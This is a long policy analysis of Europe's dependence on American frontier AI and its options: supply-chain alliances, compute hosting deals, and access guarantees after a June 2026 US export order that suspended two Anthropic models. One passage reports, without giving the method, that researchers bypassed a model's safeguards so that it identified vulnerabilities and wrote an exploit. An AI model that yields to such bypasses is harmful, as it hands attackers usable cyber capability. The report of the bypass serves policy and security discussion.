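# How Europe could secure access to frontier AI: supply-chain alliances, government demand and compute deals with US companies

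## Why Europe depends on American AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few companies build them, and the ones whose best systems Europeans can buy are American, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs set the terms of access, and the US government can override those terms. In June 2026, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026) from the Washington think tank Brookings, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users until the government lifted the controls.

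European governments have no settled answer to this dependence. One proposal is that they combine three measures: ally with other middle powers that hold parts of the AI supply chain, buy frontier models for their own administrations, and host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access. In this debate, a middle power is a state with significant economic or technological strength but no frontier lab of its own. Most European states are middle powers in this sense, as are the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

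### From chipmaking machines to applications

A frontier model is near the end of a long supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, but five broad layers are enough to show Europe's position.

The AI supply chain begins with the machines that print circuits on silicon. Europe leads at this stage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce cutting-edge chips.

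American companies design most AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. None of the three manufactures its own leading-edge chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC cuts the processors from its most advanced wafers and joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory to make the finished chip. South Korea has a leading position in this memory.

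The chips go into data centres, the largest of which now draw over a gigawatt of power, more than a medium-sized city needs. The industry uses "compute" to mean chips, data centres and power together. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, large cloud companies known as hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

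Only one of the 64 top large language models is European, Soumaya Keynes notes in The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026). Brookings cites South Korean government figures for a wider class of notable models, of which American developers produced 59 in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight.

The market for applications, the products built on top of models, is more open to competition. American suppliers dominate general-purpose software but not robotics or factory automation, where European and Japanese manufacturers have customers, engineers and decades of operating data. China is a stronger competitor there than the United States, and accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024.

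Europe is strong at the start of the AI supply chain, has an opening at the end, and is weak in the middle, in compute and models. Liu and Turobov distinguish between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where production takes place. By their count, Switzerland has nine positions in the chain through its companies but only one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. They point out that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself, so Europe can't assume it controls even its strong positions. Google DeepMind, for example, has its head office in London but an American parent.

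### How a model reaches a European user

A lab trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through many thousands of chips and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. The trained weights are in effect a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. Running a model to answer requests is called inference. Each answer uses chip time and electricity when the request is made, so a country cannot stockpile AI the way it stockpiles gas.

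Europeans can use frontier models by subscribing to a lab's app. Companies can also connect their own software to the lab's programming interface, or API, and pay by the volume of text processed, or rent the model through an American cloud provider, which may run it in a data centre in Frankfurt or Dublin. In all these cases the weights stay with the lab or its cloud partner, so users lose access if either withdraws the service.

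Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it locally, and nobody can recall the copy. But Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Import Imperatives* that open models are usually a generation behind the frontier, and nothing obliges their developers to release the next one. He also doubts that a country can rely on subscriptions and APIs, because customers can rarely enforce the conditions of access and the sellers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and product range. Europeans may also get access later. The EU obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos model about two months after a small group of American organisations did, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*.

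Whether a delay or a generation's lag matters depends on how much better the best model is than the next best, and on who else has it. Leicht argues that it will matter a great deal, because firms with weaker AI will lose to rivals with stronger AI, administrations will be overwhelmed by machine-written filings and legal challenges, and attackers will use near-frontier systems against anyone defending with weaker ones. He grants that not every use will need the best models. The security argument looks the most solid, since attackers can seek out the targets with the weakest defences. The economic argument relies on high-frequency trading, where microseconds decide who profits, and on competition among the AI labs, but most European industries do not work like that yet.

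### The gap in compute and in spending

Most European policy papers quote figures from a dataset of AI supercomputers by Epoch AI and co-authors at RAND, an American research institute. Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe’s response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, give the shares for March 2025 as 4.8% for the EU, 74.4% for the United States and 14.1% for China. They warn that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. This probably overstates Europe's share, because much of its older supercomputing capacity is public.

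Later estimates that use other methods are similar. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The most recent estimate for Europe, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, is roughly 5%, or about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, including Norway and the UK. China's share is about 11% when measured by electrical power but only about 5% by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less with the same electricity. Europe and the United States use the same hardware, so the choice of measure hardly affects the comparison between them.

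In the same forecast, European AI compute grows about tenfold by 2031, to almost 21 gigawatts, but Europe's share barely changes, ending slightly above 5%, because other regions are building too.

Europe depends on American AI because American companies invest far more in it. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's main instrument is its programme of AI gigafactories, which are large, publicly supported data centres for AI. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them, offering up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoping for €20 billion or more from private investors. The full €30 billion is about $35 billion, a twentieth of what the five American companies may spend in one year, and the gigafactories will take several years to build.

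Anthropic draws on a 2.2-gigawatt Amazon campus in the United States, as Leicht notes in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. That one campus has slightly more capacity than the estimate for all of Europe at the end of 2026. Anthropic also has capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data-centre deal.

### Where the three-part strategy comes from

*Europe 2031*, published in June 2026 by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, is a scenario of how Europe might lose its say over AI. It follows a fictional Commission official, Caroline Dubois, through events that are real up to that month and imagined afterwards. In the scenario, Europe bets on its own AI companies and passes a law requiring public bodies to run critical work on purely European cloud and AI by 2032, but the European models fall further behind. In 2029 the US government rations inference, and most of Europe is not among its favoured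 allies.

The proposals come in an epilogue, where Caroline looks back from 2034 on what she had recommended:

- Special compute zones, designated areas with ready power where permits for large AI data centres take three months instead of two years. American hyperscalers would be welcome in them. Europe would aim for 15 or perhaps 20% of world compute within five years.
- A coalition of the Netherlands, Germany, France, Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea, small enough to act without the agreement of all 27 EU members and, between them, in possession of supply-chain bottlenecks, talent and energy.
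- A push into robotics and industrial AI, with shared factory data and screening of foreign takeovers.

She adds labour-market reform on the Danish model, which affects the economics of adoption but not access. A story can illustrate how a mechanism might work, but it isn't evidence that it would. The story's most important claim, that fear of losing 15 to 20% of the world's compute would have restrained Washington, is supported only by the word of a character who had argued for it.

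Leicht wants governments to sign commercial framework agreements with the major labs, covering capabilities for the state and guarantees for private firms that buy from the same suppliers. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he describes how a country could obtain such guarantees. It would build data centres to relieve the labs' shortage of inference capacity and ask in return for frontier models "at least at parity with the US commercial market". This exchange is compute-for-access, and the guarantee is access parity, which means getting the same models at the same time and on the same terms as comparable American users.

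Shamir and Negele had already connected hosting with bargaining in their July 2025 advice to the Commission. They recommended that the EU stop seeking sovereignty over every layer and pursue "strategic indispensability", meaning building infrastructure so important to AI that the EU can negotiate continued access to compute and frontier models. Europe would still depend on American chips, but American companies would depend on European sites. Chips in Europe also fall at least partly under European law, even when a foreign company owns them.

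Shamir and Negele concede that this last point may be open to challenge under American law. US rules on foreign-made products can apply to American technology abroad, and Congress may extend the government's reach. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department license remote access to US technology. The scale of the proposal is another difficulty. Shamir and Negele propose 10% of world AI compute by 2028 and 15% by 2030, and they put the 2028 target at about 18 gigawatts. Reaching it from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 would require a ninefold increase in two years. The 2028 target is no longer realistic, though the reasoning behind it does not depend on the date.

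### Import, build, or both

Leicht makes the fullest case for importing on negotiated terms. He argues that frontier development needs capital, energy, chips, talent and enough revenue to fund the next round, and that the United States and China lead everyone else on all of these. The most ambitious projects elsewhere aim at the capacity America had a year ago. He is harshest about half-measures, arguing that a government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will keep waiting for it to succeed, and may push its ministries and firms to use inferior tools to keep it in business. He thinks governments should instead buy from several suppliers, keep the ability to switch, and run some secure infrastructure at home for national security. The weakness of this approach is that the buyer needs something to bargain with, and Leicht himself calls his list of terms "quite the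 wishlist".

Advocates of building European or allied models answer that no contract removes the seller's power to stop selling. A contribution to AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, argues that a partnership of democracies would guarantee its members access to its own models and give them a say in how developers train and control those models, which no customer gets. Leicht has also made a version of this case. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with him, reports a price of about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. That proposal is in tension with Leicht's warnings about national projects, although the sums are of a different order. Keynes dismisses a similar idea, a European frontier model for roughly €800 billion over three years, and compares it to her own dreams of Olympic sprinting. Advocates also have to explain where the chips would come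 from. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer.

Brookings proposes combining building and importing, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would pool resources for what needs scale, such as large training runs and compute, keep national control over applications, and continue buying American models where that works. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, proposes forming a coalition first, then using its members' chokepoints (stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding their output stops the rest) to win access, and only then deciding whether to build together. The Brussels think tank CFG also supports both approaches. Its *AI data centres in Europe* argues for special compute zones, and CFG has long promoted a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed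 European institution with its own compute. Doing both costs more than importing alone, and Brookings acknowledges that even its narrower programme, centred on industrial AI, would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national funding sources can supply tens of billions.

The camps agree more about the next two years than their conclusions suggest. All of them need data centres in Europe and partners in the supply chain, and even those who favour importing AI will fund some European model-building if they want a fallback. They disagree about large-scale spending and about whether American companies will be free to honour the agreements they sign.

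### The order of decisions

A government that adopts the strategy has to start with the 2026 cutoff, because it shows what a guarantee would have to withstand. It can then choose which kind of access to ask for, because an API contract, a reserved share of compute and a copy of the weights fail in different circumstances. Next it needs an accurate list of what Europe and its possible partners control, and a way to stop those partners from making separate deals with Washington.

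It is worth settling the offer only after that. Government purchases can start soonest. Data-centre capacity is worth more to the labs, but only if the power and permits arrive while compute is still scarce, so Europe should negotiate the hosting terms and the construction speed together. Earlier technology and energy deals give some idea of how well such promises are kept. The fallback is discussed last but needs money from the first budget, because nobody can assemble chips, models and trained staff in the week that access ends.

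## How access was cut and restored in 2026

The June 2026 cutoff affected two Anthropic models and lasted 18 days. It followed an argument about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April but considered too risky for general release. The model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than most human experts. Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in critical software before attackers do. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* describes a founding coalition of more than 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which could use the model only for defence.

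Most of the first users were American. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* mentions US agencies, companies and several banks, plus the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on.

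On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. It required a licence before the company could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.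 Its older models kept running.

A report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its compute suppliers, triggered the cut in access. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides of the disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the bypass enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

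Anthropic later gave the exploit task to several weaker models, and all of them could do it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A hostile government therefore lost very little when Fable 5 went offline, at least for this technique.

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

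Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic developed the filter with the US government. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious bypasses and a share of its compute for official testing. European customers regained access but had no part in setting these terms.

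### Which Mythos the EU got, and when

Published accounts of the EU's wait for Mythos range from two to five months. They use different events to mark the start and end of the wait, and Mythos had three versions by September.

The events began when Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, into Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the decision on 1 June. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, because the EU first had to set up secure arrangements for using the model. Some outlets had nevertheless treated the matter as settled. The two months in AI Frontiers' account probably run from April to this invitation.

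The export order then interrupted the talks. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told ENISA access was no longer possible. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some existing testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the Preview. The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which would explain why those testers kept access. It doesn't explain why ENISA lost its invitation, and Anthropic did not publish its criteria for access.

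On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was five months after Mythos was first announced and about three months after the offer to ENISA and the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic had already launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, for approved partners on 1 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that neither ENISA nor AISI had it.

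| Model | First users | What the EU had |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Glasswing members, mostly American | An offer to ENISA around 1 June, which Anthropic withdrew after the order |
| Fable 5 (9 June) | General public | Normal access until 12 June and again from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 (9 June) | Selected Glasswing partners | ENISA testing, confirmed on 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Approved partners | No ENISA access when the Commission confirmed Mythos 5 |

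The order accounts for only part of this delay, because ENISA waited another ten weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. At the end of June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when to readmit international Glasswing partners. The EU and Anthropic also spent months negotiating the scope of access, including how far the company could see into EU systems. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

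The Commission had some leverage of its own, because it could enforce the EU's AI Act from August. In May a spokesman said it would use these powers to get Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Nobody has said whether this made a difference.

A government negotiating access therefore has to deal with the lab's release policy as well as US law. The informal part may be harder to contest, because no order was left to challenge after 30 June.

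### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually puts a type of item on a public control list and specifies the destinations for which exporters need a licence.

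BIS can also tell a single company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. The first lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce applied both powers to every foreign person in every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

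The order covered foreigners inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. So blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply.

The most disputed step was treating remote use of a model as an export even though the weights never leave the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives seems to have agreed, because BIS would hardly need the House's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, if it already had authority over remote access.

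Commerce could defend its position in at least two ways. First, it could argue that access slowly releases the technology, because someone can send a model a huge number of questions and train a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument, known as distillation, and replies that the deemed-export rule already excludes compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberattack tool. That could justify blocking those answers, but the letter covered the two models as a whole.

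The objections look stronger than the defences, but they didn't help anyone at the time. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving little urgency for a court to rule. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A European buyer should assume that any American lab would obey a similar order, even one with a weak legal basis.

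### The rule Washington had dropped

The United States had tried once before to put frontier models under export control. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Developers could therefore tell in advance whether a model was covered. Open-weight models were exempt. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without an individual licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo.

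The rule also sorted countries into three tiers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under an arms embargo faced near-total restriction, and all other countries had a cap on the computing power they could import. The tiers split the EU. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands in the top tier, but not Austria, Greece, Poland or Portugal.

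The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before the main obligations took effect. It formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). When Commerce wrote to Anthropic, BIS had not yet repealed the rule but had never enforced it.

For European users, the Diffusion Rule would have been milder than the June order. It controlled the transfer of weights, so a hospital in Warsaw could have kept sending prompts to an American model, even though Poland was in the middle tier. It also had published thresholds and a list of allies. The June order had neither, and it treated a German ministry the same as a Russian one. But a standing rule for allies could divide the EU as the old tiers did, because its larger members might be tempted to accept good terms that leave out the rest.

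### Europe asks for a guarantee

On 13 June, Euronews ran the headline *"Wake-up call"* (2026). President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski write that some businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy.

G7 leaders meeting in Évian, France, that week discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. This was the obvious fix, since it would have separated allies from adversaries. Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the discussion produced no guarantee and that US controls on frontier models have only tightened since. Ten days after the discussion was reported, Commerce created a group of trusted partners for Mythos 5, but its members were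 American.

The EU tried again at the end of June, when it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative for a Western AI supply-chain alliance. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he came home without even an informal promise. France had objected to EU membership until it received informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy US chip export controls, for instance on ASML's machines.

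This is the most useful evidence so far on what Europe can get by asking. Washington wanted the EU's signature and was willing to promise restraint in its demands on European exports, but it would not limit its own freedom to withhold American technology. This suggests that joining an alliance is not enough to win such a limit, though one attempt, made within weeks of the shutdown, doesn't prove that a better offer would fail.

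### What the United States has put in place

President Trump signed the main American instrument, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, before the cutoff. It set up voluntary government review of frontier models. Developers may share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

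Some of this testing was already under way. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Review before release does not protect a model from a later order, since Fable 5 had been through it. The US government can also influence a launch without an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, another AI developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

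In August the White House went through its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then declined to publish it. Critics worry that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the document (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). While the framework remains secret, foreign governments cannot tell what priority their users have for access.

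On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither the accord nor the December agreement requires anyone to provide US allies with access to AI.

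The November rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule is binding, but its new controls cover chips. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will supply significant computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. It also adds licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. European data-centre operators will have to check who their customers are, but the rule gives European users no right to American models.

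As of early December 2026, no published US rule guarantees allies access to frontier models or exempts them from another letter like the one in June. The Diffusion Rule's top tier, which no longer exists, was the closest thing to a formal status for allies.

### Kill switch or accident

One reading of the June order is that the United States showed it can cut off its allies' access to frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey come close to this view. They argue the order showed that Washington can withdraw a commercial model without notice, that it did so without publishing criteria or exempting allies, and that the precedent is unlikely to stay limited to one company or administration.

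Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode*. He argues that the US decision, whether right or wrong as a response to a security concern, was not a deliberate move against Europe. Reiners also considers the fear overblown. He describes the decision as a knee-jerk reaction with the only tool available, and points out that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce allies than shutting down its most profitable companies. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States resorts to emergency controls and private pressure because it has no standard process for judging security risks in frontier models.

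The second reading of the motive is much better supported. The complaint came from an American company, American customers lost access too, and there is no report that Washington asked Europe for anything in exchange for restoring it. Anthropic was also already fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, which suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic played a part.

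An accident does not explain what happened afterwards, though. US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while ENISA waited until September. According to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for pre-release testing, although similar US bodies had access. Some of this may be Anthropic's own caution, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The most likely account is that Washington took a domestic security measure without thinking much about allies, and that American users have since had priority for the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Ordinary commercial models have so far stayed open to Europeans.

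### What each reading means for a guarantee

If the June cutoff was mainly an accident, a negotiated guarantee has a fair chance of working, because the remedy is a change in procedure. The United States could approve allied users in advance, promise notice and consultation, and exempt those users from emergency orders unless it has a specific concern about them. The letter of 26 June shows that Commerce can write an exemption for named organisations within two weeks. An agreement would have to get European organisations onto the exemption list before the next emergency.

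Such an exemption only works if the lab can tell exempt users from everyone else. In June Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so American customers lost access too. The government had a reason to end the outage quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes. Identity checks would create a new risk, because a lab that can verify nationality could cut off Europe alone, with far less harm to Washington. European negotiators should therefore ask for the exemption and the checks together, and refuse the checks without the exemption.

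If the June cutoff was a demonstration of power, or if a later administration uses it as one, procedural safeguards will not be enough. The lab has to obey a government order whatever its contract says, and an administration that wants leverage over Europe will not feel bound by a consultation clause. A guarantee would then hold only if the United States would lose something it values by breaking it, or if Europeans already had a copy of the model that nobody could switch off.

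The US government is unlikely to lose its power to cut off access to frontier models. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and the Remote Access Security Act would put orders like the one in June on firmer legal ground. A European government can realistically negotiate over when Washington uses this power and whom it exempts. That requires an agreement with the US government, because no contract with Anthropic alone would have kept European users online on the evening of 12 June.

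## Choosing which kind of access to ask for

A promise of "guaranteed access" could mean a stable price, a fair share of compute when it runs short, or a copy of the model that keeps working if political relations break down. These kinds of access differ enormously in cost, and most of a country's users need only the cheaper ones. Before negotiating, a government should work out what each of its institutions would lose, and how fast, if access got worse.

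### Three ways to lose access

Leicht ranks the risks by severity. The mildest is overcharging, where a supplier raises its prices or stops offering its full-strength model on the old terms, and a customer who has built everything around that model has to accept. He recommends that buyers stay able to switch. Their data-centre contracts should allow more than one lab's models, and they should control the software that connects a model to their files and procedures, so that they can replace the model without rebuilding the rest.

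Rationing is a more serious risk. Leicht compares AI exporters to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, because they could hold back supply to keep prices up, or move scarce compute to training runs and American customers. Contracts offer weak protection, since a supplier can always claim a constraint that the contract doesn't cover. He recommends buying from suppliers that run their models in different places, such as Norway, the Gulf and local hyperscaler data centres. Domestic compute would help more, but he warns that it brings major trade-offs.

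Leicht's comparison for a complete cutoff is Russia. He thinks no country can affordably remove this risk, because running its whole economy on its own models and chips would bankrupt it before the emergency came. He would limit the damage with high-security data centres for national-security work and a second-tier developer, such as Mistral, that European allies keep in business as a joint fallback.

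A remedy for one risk may be useless against another. A ministry with three interchangeable American suppliers is well protected against a price rise, but it would have no supplier left if a US order cut off all three. A sovereign data centre would keep the ministry running under such an order, but it is far too expensive to build just to avoid a price rise.

### Scarcity is not the same as denial

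Rationing can happen without hostile intent. Leicht's *Cut Off* contrasts frontier AI with ordinary software, which a company can supply to one more customer at almost no cost. Each extra user of a frontier model takes chip time from somebody else, so a large market can't rely on its buying power alone. AI Frontiers gives two signs of the shortage at Anthropic. The company tightened peak-hour limits for paying users in March 2026, and by May it had agreed to rent compute from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

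Leicht doubts that efficiency gains will solve this. He argues that they make last year's capability cheap, but that each new frontier model costs more than the one before. Prices since then suggest that the best model may not always cost more than the last. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) priced Mythos Preview in April at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the stronger November version at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less. However, newer models may use more tokens per task, and a lower price does not prove that capacity is plentiful, so scarcity could still be a problem.

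Under political denial, a lab may have plenty of capacity and still be unable to sell. The US government might restrict a model over a security concern or, as Leicht expects, use its control over access to win concessions in unrelated disputes. More data centres relieve scarcity directly, but they help prevent denial only by giving American companies a reason to lobby against it.

The two can also merge. Leicht points to the GAIN Act, a proposal to give American buyers first refusal on American chips, and suggests that a similar rule could one day cover tokens. A European government therefore needs the lab to promise it a share of capacity during a shortage, and the US government to promise not to block the lab from delivering it.

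### Four grades of access

Access parity means that European users get the same treatment as "comparable" American users, but an American bakery, a power company and the National Security Agency get different levels of access. In 80,000 Hours, Leicht distinguishes parity on the open market, parity in restricted programmes and parity with the US government. Holding model weights in Europe is a fourth level of access.

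| Grade | Who must agree | Security conditions | Would it have survived June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial parity | The lab | Ordinary customer checks | Parity yes, access no: everyone lost Fable 5 |
| Restricted programmes | The lab, with US government involvement at the top | Vetting, secure devices, monitoring | No: American partners got Mythos 5 back first |
| Parity with US government users | The US government and the lab | Shared security standards, checks on ties to China | Only with an exemption already in place |
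| Weights in secure European data centres | The lab; Washington can demand a licence | Protection against theft and espionage | Probably, if a European state ran them itself |

**Commercial parity** gives a company almost everything it would get from restricted access, unless it works in cybersecurity or sensitive biology. Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic, their scores differ only where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

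The June order barred only foreigners from using Fable 5, but the model went offline in every market. Leicht, speaking while it was offline, called the cutoff a "red herring" for this kind of guarantee because nobody had broken parity. With working identity checks, however, the order would have produced the unequal access that parity should prevent. Leicht also argues that security concerns about a model can't be very serious if any American firm can buy it, but the June order shows that Washington doesn't always reason this way.

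**Restricted programmes** matter to people who search for vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners, and on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose code is so widely used that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. NATO was among the members, according to Techzine.

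On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the top tier of a wider scheme. The conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) are now the best guide to what a European applicant would face:

- Defense Access is for incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. Individuals and organisations can apply, there is no default limit on users, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
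- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks and exploit writing, for up to 75 people. Applicants must have background checks, devices under their own control and limits on outbound network traffic. Government teams can apply. The target is two weeks, but reviews are taking longer.
- Specialized Access is for high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target for a decision.

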